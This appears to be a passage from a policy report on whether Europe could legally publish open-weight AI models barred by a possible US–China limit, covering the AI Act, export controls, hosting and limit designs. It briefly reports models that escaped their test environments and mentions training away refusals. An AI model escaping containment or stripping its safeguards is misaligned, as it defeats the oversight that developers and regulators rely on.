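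It is also disputed whether the Act covers a model before it reaches the market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before that point, and specialists quoted in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* doubted that it applied to the summer's incidents. A Commission official disagreed, reasoning that a model that escapes from its test environment can affect the EU market. That reasoning would not cover a finished model still on a laboratory's server. The Commission might know about such a model, because providers must report large training runs in advance, but it would have weaker grounds to intervene before publication than after, when intervening would no longer help.

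The Commission may have a faster procedure. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the provider appeared at first sight to have broken the Act. Companies would otherwise get at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it kept this power. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* mentions access to models, independent experts and written observations, but not interim measures. Even if the power survived, the Commission would need evidence of a breach, such as a missing notification, so it could not use the power against a developer that had followed the Act and only ignored a foreign agreement.

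### Moving a laboratory's legal seat

A laboratory that moved to France or Germany and published a model there would be its provider, and would have all the safety duties if the model carried systemic risk.

The main obstacle is export law in the developer's home country. Weights trained in California or Hangzhou have to be sent abroad before anyone can publish them from Paris, and sending a controlled file abroad is usually itself an export. According to ChinaTalk, China's October draft would still apply to a company that re-registered abroad, as Manus did. American rules currently do not restrict most published software, but a limit on publishing weights would have to change that.

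The laboratory could leave its weights behind and retrain its model in Europe. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take three to four months on the 13,800 chips that Mistral is installing near Paris. Mistral borrowed $830 million for that installation, or about $60,000 a chip. A relocated laboratory would have to raise a similar sum, buy the chips from an American supplier and find a data centre with enough power.

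A developer releasing a model from Europe would also need its staff, some of whom might be American. The United States sometimes applies export rules to individual citizens, wherever they work. When it restricted help for advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule on model releases would bar American researchers from working on a restricted model in Paris, even for a French employer.

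European authorities would probably have months of warning, because it is easy to notice a company moving its headquarters, hiring people and building a computing cluster. An American or Chinese agency would have the same warning, and stronger powers over the people and files still in its country.

### Publishing through a European subsidiary

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company is the provider if it has someone else develop a model and places that model on the market under its own name. A European subsidiary that published its parent's model under its own name would therefore be the provider. If the release carried only the parent's brand, the provider would probably be the parent.

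A subsidiary would have the same duties as a relocated laboratory but would find them harder to meet. For a systemic-risk model, it would need technical documentation of how its parent trained and tested the model. China's draft restricts the export of architecture designs and training techniques as well as weights, so the parent might be unable to send that documentation lawfully. A subsidiary with no revenue could be fined at most €15 million, unless the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases.

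A subsidiary's separate legal identity gives it little protection from its parent's government. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have also covered foreign companies that Americans own or control, and a release limit could follow the same model. According to ChinaTalk, the question about contract-free exports on China's registration form may also be meant to cover code shared within a corporate group. Both governments could also act on the parent directly, as Washington did in June with an order to Anthropic that took effect immediately.

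Black Forest Labs licenses the FLUX weights through its American corporation, so a limit on American companies might cover models it makes in Freiburg. It could license future models through its German arm, but its investors and customers in the United States would still expose it to American pressure.

### Retraining weights that are already public

A European company that starts from published weights does not need permission to export anything from China or the United States. Licences such as Apache 2.0 let it modify and republish a model, and the October draft excludes technology that is already public. Building on published weights also takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

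It might not even become a provider. The Commission's indicator is whether retraining used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The largest Chinese models released by October had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is about 6.7 × 10^24. For comparison, Mistral spent the three weeks between the preview and release of Large 4 on further reinforcement learning. If its whole cluster of 3,800 chips had worked on nothing else, at 30 per cent of peak speed, it would have performed

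3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 1.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is below the threshold, and the real figure was probably lower because the same data centres were also serving customers. Yet the extra training raised the model's Terminal-Bench score by 13 points. A company could make a similar improvement to a large Chinese model and still count only as a user under this measure. The Chinese developer would remain the provider of the original model, but nobody would have a provider's duties for the improvement.

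The guidelines treat the one-third figure only as an indicator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they exceed a third. In a dispute, the company would cite the FAQ and the Commission would cite the guidelines. If the Commission won and the original model carried systemic risk, the retrained model would be presumed to carry it too, and the company would have to notify the Commission and meet the safety duties.

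The Commission would probably learn of a release late, because modifiers who consider themselves below the threshold do not notify it. The AI Office already relies partly on the press to learn about the largest companies in the field. A member state with a suitable national security power could act sooner, but only if it knew the release was coming.

Retraining public models would become less useful over time if a limit stopped new American and Chinese releases, because the best starting weights would grow older. European companies would then have to build on Mistral's models or on one another's work.

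### Reposting a leaked or older copy

Anyone with enough storage can repost a model. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Someone who reposts another developer's weights under the original name is not the provider, so the developer remains the provider of a model it published before the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* confirms that hosting an upload does not make a repository the provider.

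A leaked model that its developer never published may have no provider. The Act treats a model as on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and it is not clear that a thief giving away files does so. The Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model, but the developer would be the victim of the leak and would have no control over the copies.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site that learns it is storing illegal content must act quickly or risk liability. A leaked model file might count as illegal content, since the developer could claim that the uploader had stolen its trade secrets. An old copy with a permissive licence would become illegal in Europe only if a European government made it so, even if the United States and China had since banned new releases of the same kind.

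Developers have reacted differently to leaks of their models. In 2023, Meta sent its first Llama model to approved researchers. Someone shared the files publicly within about a week, and Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch confirmed the leak and joked that the uploader might consider giving credit. In both cases, the files stayed in circulation.

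Reposting an older model gives the public no new capability, though it keeps the model available if its developer takes it down. A leaked unpublished model could undercut a limit completely, whether it was hosted in Europe or elsewhere.

The table compares the routes. The times are estimates, assuming that the authority already knows about the plan and that Europe has not adopted the limit.

| Route | Provider under the AI Act | Duties on a systemic-risk model | Who could act first | Likely time |
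|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory moves to Europe | The laboratory | All safety and documentation duties | Home government, before the weights leave | Days |
| European subsidiary publishes | The company whose name is on the release | The same, with papers from the parent | Home government, through the parent | Days |
| European company retrains public weights | Often only the original developer | None for a modest change, unless the Commission objects | A member state or the Commission | Weeks to months |
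| Someone reposts a copy | The original developer, or possibly nobody | None for the person reposting | The hosting site | Hours, for that site only |

### Whether dual-use law covers weights

Export control law could stop a release that the AI Act allows. Under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU is an export, so uploading weights to a site accessible worldwide should count. But exporters normally need a licence only for items listed in Annex I, which has no entry for model weights as such. The nearest entry covers software specially designed to create or control programs that break into computers. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for that, but a model retrained only to attack networks might be.

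Weights are awkward to classify under the regulation, which defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so they fit better under "technology", which covers the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Biden administration's withdrawn rule on closed weights also classified them as technology, and China's October draft lists weights among technologies.

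Whether weights count as software or technology makes little difference to the exemption, because Annex I excludes both when they are "in the public domain". The exemption, which also covered free encryption software, depends on whether people may pass the files on. Weights published online under Apache 2.0 therefore qualify, while weights under a licence that forbids redistribution do not. Large 4 probably qualifies too, because its licence restricts selling hosted access to the model but not passing on the files. A model offered only to selected customers would not qualify.

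It is less clear whether the exemption covers a first release, because it refers to material that somebody *has made* available. On one reading, publishing the weights puts them in the public domain, so no release ever needs a licence. On the other, the weights are still controlled when the developer uploads them, so the developer needs a licence first.

The closest European precedent supports the second reading. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam to get an export licence before sending the American journal *Science* a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. He obtained one under protest. A court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside two years later because the hospital already had its licence and so no longer had a stake in the outcome. The legal question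 therefore remains open. Unlike model weights, however, the virus was on the control list.

One way a government could fill the gap is to add weights to a national control list on grounds of public security, as the Dutch did with immersion lithography machines. The notes that exempt public material are part of Annex I, so a national list could omit them. The Dutch announced their rule in March 2023 and began enforcing it almost six months later.

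The quicker option is to use Article 4, which lets an authority demand a licence for an unlisted item after telling the exporter that the item may be intended for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Licensing officials normally use this power for a particular shipment to a suspicious buyer. Applying it to a model that anyone can download would be new, but a test showing that the model could help make a biological weapon would give officials an argument for doing so.

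Some governments have broader national powers. Section 6 of Germany's foreign trade law lets the economics ministry restrict an individual transaction with a foreign country to avert a specific danger to security. Such an order expires after six months unless the government turns it into a general rule. The ministry could probably use this power in time if it learned of a dangerous release a week beforehand. It would have to show that the particular model was dangerous, and a US–China limit would not prove that.

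### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

A developer in Zurich or London would still have to comply with the AI Act if people in the EU could download its model, unless it clearly excluded the EU from distribution and use. The Commission can fine such a developer, but would have difficulty collecting from a company with no EU assets. A developer based outside the EU would therefore be somewhat freer of the Act in practice than its text implies, but would lose the EU market.

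Neither Switzerland nor the United Kingdom has a law of its own that requires a developer to test a general-purpose model before release. Switzerland decided in 2025 not to copy the AI Act and to rely mainly on changes to existing laws. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot forbid a release.

Switzerland and Britain can both require export licences. Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs issues them under the Goods Control Act, using lists that largely match the EU's and contain the same exemption for public material. In Britain, ministers can extend the control list by order, and they used this power in 2024 to add several quantum and chip technologies. But section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 bars them from interfering more than necessary with "the making of information generally available to the public".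 Whether model weights count as such information is untested. If they do, ministers would have to justify blocking their publication more carefully than blocking a private sale.

The Swiss government has the broader emergency power. The constitution lets the Federal Council issue temporary orders to protect the country's interests or security. In November 2007 it ordered the destruction of files from a criminal case against three Swiss engineers because they included designs for nuclear weapons. The case shows that Switzerland can treat digital files as too dangerous to keep, though the police already held these files and nobody had published them.

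Switzerland is also exposed to American pressure over chips, despite its neutrality. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, gave 18 close allies largely unrestricted access to advanced processors, but Switzerland was not among them. If the United States restricted chip sales to punish a release, the Swiss project behind Apertus would depend on a similar American decision for its access to chips. Britain, which was among the 18, would have more to lose.

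### Hugging Face as host

Whoever published the weights would need somewhere to host them, and Hugging Face is the obvious place. It has more than three million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia. Its three founders are French, but it is an American company, so an American order could already apply to it. If that order barred American companies from hosting restricted models, regardless of who made them, it could also cover a European developer's weights.

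Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In early December it still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is reviewing whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). By late November that review had become part of a broader antitrust investigation of Nvidia (*What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*, 2026).

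Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". He resigned in November, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. During his absence, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company would "keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever", as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported. Both companies would still have to obey government restrictions. Nvidia warned American regulators in a filing that such restrictions might harm the platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) specifies that the warning covered restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin.

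As Hugging Face's new owner, Nvidia would also be open to pressure from Beijing. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret, and provisionally found in 2025 that Nvidia had broken its commitments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. Nvidia has a great deal of business in China to lose, while Hugging Face alone has little. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, a site owned by Nvidia would have reason to satisfy both governments.

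European regulators may get some influence over the purchase. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) predicts that they will examine it closely. If the Commission reviews the purchase, it could ask for a commitment that Hugging Face will treat all developers alike. But merger control protects competition, and such a commitment would not override an American order.

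Losing access to Hugging Face would be inconvenient but would not prevent a release. Mistral announced its first model in 2023 with a link to a file-sharing network, where people who download a file also pass it on to others. A server with a 10-gigabit connection, which many universities have, can send the 610-gigabyte compressed version of Large 4 in about eight minutes, or roughly 175 copies a day, and each recipient could then share it again. The developer would lose the audience, the automatic connections to other software and the reassurance that a file is genuine. These losses would deter casual users much more than determined attackers.

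### Arguments for and against a haven

The European companies that defend open weights have not publicly asked Europe to host models that another government has barred, though their arguments for openness come close. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter urging the US government not to limit open-weight models unduly, arguing that such models widen access, increase competition and give businesses more control over their technology. Delangue signed the letter, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had made similar arguments in interviews. However, asking a government not to create a restriction is much easier to support than helping others get around one.

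Mensch argues from sovereignty that Europe should not depend on models that other governments can withdraw without asking it. Applied to release limits, his argument means that Europe should decide for itself which weights its companies may publish. Europe could do so and still restrict some releases, for example if a European government tested a model and reached the same conclusion as Washington and Beijing.

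A third consideration is research. Nobody has made this argument about a haven, so the reasoning here is this report's own. If the United States and China kept their strongest weights private, researchers elsewhere could study those models only by sending them questions. With the weights, they could examine what happens inside a model, repeat one another's experiments and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Europe could offer these benefits without publishing the weights, by giving approved researchers access to a model on a public supercomputer. This would serve researchers better than it would serve Ecosia or a ministry that wants its own copy.

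The arguments against a haven are also mostly untested in public debate. Someone could use weights published in Paris to attack a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio. France held its nuclear tests in the Pacific, far from French voters, but a country cannot move the risk from published weights elsewhere. Europe might get the benefit of a capable model more safely if a European company hosted it instead of publishing the weights.

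Releasing restricted models from Europe would also make the EU's position on safety difficult to defend. The Commission is pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments. Newsit notes that formal investigations could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. It would be awkward for Brussels to investigate the two companies while weights that Washington considered too dangerous to release were published from the EU. Some organisations would also object because a haven that tolerated lightly tested releases would be incompatible with full enforcement of the AI Act, which civil society groups urged EU leaders to support in November, according to Uuk.

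The EU is unlikely to become a haven without rules. The AI Act gives developers no right to publish a dangerous model, and it requires developers of models above its compute threshold to test them before release and reduce the risks. A developer that meets these duties could still use Europe to publish a model banned elsewhere. This option is most appealing when a foreign limit applies to a model because of its size or training compute and tests find no dangerous ability. If the tests do find one, the Commission would have its own reasons to stop the release, whatever Washington and Beijing had agreed.

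## Three possible US–China limits and their effect on European models

Whether European developers could release models that the United States and China restrict depends partly on what the limit covers. The two countries could agree on at least three kinds of limit, each with some precedent in draft law, official statements or published proposals. A size limit would bar the publication of weights for models above a set amount of training compute or number of parameters. A capability test would require developers to show, before publishing, that a model gives no serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A frontier ban would keep open releases behind the best models, either by ranking or by a delay in months.

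By 5 December 2026 neither government had publicly proposed any of these limits to the other. Both have signed a broader APEC statement that favours open models. In July APEC's 21 members backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase would be compatible with a capability test but hardly with a frontier ban. No EU country belongs to APEC, so Europe had no say in the statement.

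### European models against the three designs

China's October draft supplies numbers for a size limit: 10^26 FLOP or two trillion parameters. A model's distance from either threshold can be counted in doublings:

doublings = log2(threshold ÷ present value)

Training Mistral Large 4 probably took between 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, judging by Mistral's chips and training time. The higher estimate is a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so training compute would have to double about 2.3 times to reach it. From the lower estimate, it would have to double about 2.7 times.

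| Model | Training compute in FLOP (doublings to 10^26) | Parameters (doublings to 2 trillion) | Capability test | Frontier ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.5–2 × 10^25 (2.3–2.7) | 1.05 trillion (0.9) | Could fail on cyber, depending on the pass mark | Covered if cyber rankings count |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 7.1–7.6 × 10^24 (3.7–3.8) | 70 billion (4.8) | Would probably pass | Covered only if rankings for small languages count |
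| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Not published | 5.6 billion (8.5) | Makes images, so hardly relevant | Covered if rankings of image models count |
| Kyutai's Moshi | About 10^23 (10) | 7 billion (8.2) | Would almost certainly pass | Probably not covered |

None of the four models reaches the size limit. The entries for the capability test are judgements, because no common test exists and the Apertus team tested its first release only lightly for dangerous abilities.

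### A size limit

Mistral is closer to the parameter threshold than to the compute threshold. Large 3 had 675 billion parameters, and Large 4, ten months later, had about 1.6 times as many. Another increase by the same factor would give about 1.6 trillion, and one more would give 2.5 trillion. Mistral could stay under the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

Mistral can't easily avoid the compute threshold if it wants a much stronger model. It is installing 13,800 chips near Paris, 3.6 times as many as it used for Large 4. If the new chips are as fast as the old ones, using all of them to train one model for 83 to 110 days, instead of 60, would take 10^26 FLOP. Mistral could therefore cross the threshold in 2027, though it also has customers to serve.

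American companies are well past that point. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP. It put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, at least 23 times the estimate for Large 4. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Size is a poor guide to which open models are strongest. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 1 trillion parameters, scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, scored 44. Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with 320 billion parameters, and Large 4 scored 38 with more than three times as many. A limit of two trillion parameters would have barred Kimi K3 but allowed Xiaomi's higher-scoring model.

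The threshold might also change. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). China's commerce ministry has said it will remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced. The Straits Times describes the two-trillion condition as applying to models trained on "important data", whereas ChinaTalk treats it as sufficient on its own. A European government copying the rule would have to know which interpretation is correct.

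A limit at this level would not constrain European developers at first, so Europe could try to get something in return for accepting it, such as a guarantee of American chips. That guarantee would matter a lot to Mistral, which cannot reach the threshold without them. Because Mistral depends on these chips, an American threat to cut off access would also be credible. Washington already restricts Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad, so it is trying to control the use of chips as well as their sale.

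The same distance from the threshold also makes the limit easy to ignore. The AI Act already requires safety work on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could reply that its own rule is ten times stricter. That would be true of testing, but the Act allows such models to be published. The argument for undercutting the limit would arise only once Mistral finished a model above it. If that model passed European safety tests, the French government could argue that a size-based rule was blocking a safe product. The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold, but blocking the release on size alone would take a new EU law or a national measure, most obviously a French one.

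Much lower thresholds would affect Europe immediately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The first large Apertus model used almost seven times that much. The proposed limit applies to training itself, so developers could not avoid it by keeping a model closed. At 10^24 FLOP, Europe would give up its present models, and a promise of chips would be worth little because developers could not use them for larger runs.

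### A capability test before publication

A test that models must pass before release is the closest of the three designs to something a senior official has discussed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release. A shared test would need an agreed set of tasks, a pass mark and an institution both governments trusted to run it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a treaty under which a network of public AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development. European institutes could take part in the network even if Europe had not negotiated the treaty.

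The choice of test could decide the result. Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index appears to be the average of three tests, since the component scores that Tom's Hardware lists average to the index scores. The preview of Large 4 scored 51, 16 and 82 per cent, for an average of 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 63, 37 and zero, for an average of 33, because it declined some of the tasks. On the two tests where both produced results, Astra was better. Had it also scored 82 on the third, its average would have been

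(63 + 37 + 82) ÷ 3 ≈ 61,

well above Large 4's. The index partly measures whether a model will do the work. That is useful to a customer, but a regulator deciding on publication needs to know what the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals.

The maximum score allowed matters as much. When Mistral released Large 4, it reported a Cyber Index score of 51, against 56 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 57 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A maximum of 55 would have allowed Large 4 and stopped releases as strong as the two Chinese models. A maximum of 50 would have stopped Large 4 too, while the two stronger models remained online. A sensible rule would set an absolute maximum and also compare each new model with those people can already download. Biological assistance is harder to judge from outside, since the published results for Large 4 concern cybersecurity.

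Europe has a direct interest in accepting a limit based on a capability test, because a dangerous release would harm its own hospitals and companies too. Such a limit would also fit the British government's call for measures based on evidence and the Commission's demand that companies prove their services safe. Of the three designs, only a capability test could give the Commission evidence for using its current powers. If a test showed that a model posed a serious systemic risk, the AI Act would allow the AI Office to ask the provider to hold the model back, regardless of who had designed the test.

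An EU government might still prefer to ignore the agreement and rely on the AI Act's Code of Practice. Signatories of the Code choose their own level of acceptable risk, so Mistral could decide a model was ready to release even if the same test result led Washington to demand that it stay private.

Mistral would have a serious argument for publishing anyway. Besides the need to prove that flaws are real, Mistral points out that losing access to a model in the middle of an attack is a security risk. When the weights came out, Pierre Stock said, "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist" (CNA, *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*). The security argument is good for models about as strong as those already available, but much weaker for a model that would give attackers new capabilities, since defenders could use such a model on a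 monitored server.

The United States could encourage Europe to accept a limit by giving European security agencies access to its best cyber models, and could refuse that access to governments that allowed the release of a failing model. When it restored some access to Anthropic's Mythos this summer, it did so at first only for certain American organisations. China could offer to require its developers to reduce the cyber abilities of their open models, which would benefit European defenders. Tencent and Moonshot have already done this for some models.

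### A ban on open releases near the frontier

A ranking rule that copied the October draft's top-ten condition could cover models that rules based only on general ability would not. Mistral said that the preview of Large 4 was among the top five models in the world on the Cyber Index. That ranking would have brought it under the ban, even though it depended partly on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 refusing tasks. The condition could also cover FLUX 3 Image Klein.

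A delay rule would be simpler to explain. Suppose that developers may publish a model's weights only N months after some other model, open or closed, first reached the same level of ability. If a developer's models trail the leader by L months, its extra wait is

wait = N − L,

or zero if L is larger than N. Christian Kroll of Ecosia thought Mistral's earlier models were a year behind. Suppose that L is 12 for Mistral and 3 for the best Chinese open developers. A 12-month delay would then hold back the Chinese models for nine months and Mistral's not at all, so that equally able Chinese and French models would come out together. With an 18-month delay the Chinese developers would wait 15 months and Mistral six.

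Mistral might therefore gain from a moderate delay, because its main open competitors would lose their lead. This is the best reason for Europe to accept a delay, or at least not to oppose it. As long as European models trailed by more than N months, their developers would release the same models whether or not they obeyed the rule.

The rule would start to hurt European developers when they caught up. A French company that matched the best American models would have to keep its weights private for N months, while its closed competitors could sell access to equivalent models immediately. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs objected to this kind of enforced gap in September. The temptation to undercut the rule would also be greatest once European developers caught up, because a company that published near the frontier while Chinese developers waited would attract open-weight users worldwide.

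Governments would have trouble running a delay rule even if they supported it. Someone would have to establish when a model first reached a given level, and leading laboratories have models that they never release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September. If the delay could start with an unreleased model, the company that owned it would have to reveal its results. If only released models counted, a laboratory could delay everyone else's open releases by keeping its best model private.

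Nothing in the AI Act lets the Commission stop a release because a model ranks too high. The Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law, or member states would have to use their own export powers. The French government would matter most, but its interests are divided because its investment bank holds shares in Mistral and its armed forces are a customer. Washington could threaten to withhold chips, or bar Hugging Face from hosting the weights. Beijing would have less leverage than before, because the ban would already have stopped the new Chinese weights that companies like Ecosia rely on, but it would still have its controls on minerals.

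### Closed models and a seat at the table

All three designs would be easier for Europe to accept if they also covered closed models. A US–China limit that exempted hosted access, as China's draft does, would hurt Mistral and leave most of the American companies' business untouched. European critics suspected in September that American calls for restraint were designed to protect the leading companies, and such a limit would give those critics much better evidence.

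It would also be a bad deal for China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open models. Beijing would presumably want something in return, most obviously advanced chips. According to a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An agreement that also covered closed models might be easier to reach, since both sides would be giving something up. A capability test could be applied to closed models too, although a hosted model could pass with filters that would be useless on downloadable weights.

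Europe is not part of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, and the White House accord of September includes only American companies. Spain's digital minister drew a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation in September, which suggests what an excluded country might ask for. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civil nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The equivalent for Europe might be guaranteed access to the strongest hosted models, or a role in testing them. China has made a smaller offer to other countries, promising easier technology exports for joint projects among members of its World AI Cooperation Organization.

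Some writers think middle powers, countries with influence but without a leading AI industry, should not wait for the superpowers to involve them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together or others would decide for them. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues proposed that these countries agree on limits among themselves and use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to join. Europe has at least one strong means of pressure, because advanced chipmakers cannot do without ASML's machines. The Dutch government has hinted at using this pressure, but only to protect ASML's sales. Using it to influence a safety agreement would put those sales at risk for a less immediate benefit.

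### Whether European models lag too far behind to matter

One objection to this comparison is that European models are too weak for anyone in Washington or Beijing to care about. The evidence on general ability supports this. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model 46 and Large 4 38, so Large 4 trails the best open model by more than that model trails Astra. Large 4 is also expensive for its score. At list prices, it cost $1.13 per task in these tests, compared with $0.13 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, but that estimate is a year old, and index points cannot be converted directly into months.

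The gap is smaller in cybersecurity. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported in July that Z.AI's GLM 5.2, an older open model, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. In Tom's Hardware's comparison, the Large 4 preview scored highest on the test of reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it, with 82 per cent against 79 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It did badly on the other two tests, so this result doesn't make it the best model for attackers. But a developer that is far behind overall can still be near the front in the one ability that a limit is meant to control.

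Comparing training compute also exaggerates the gap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the figure for Large 4. Large 4 is almost certainly the better model, because developers now train models more efficiently. A European model could therefore be dangerous even if its developer trained it with well under 10^26 FLOP.

The lag also depends on whether other open developers keep publishing, as they have so far. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under China's new rules and completed open releases within a week of the draft. The claim comes from a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster, which has reason to reassure. If a limit stopped such releases, the best open model would stay at about its present level, and a developer one year behind would catch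 up in roughly a year. Its next release after that could undercut the agreement.
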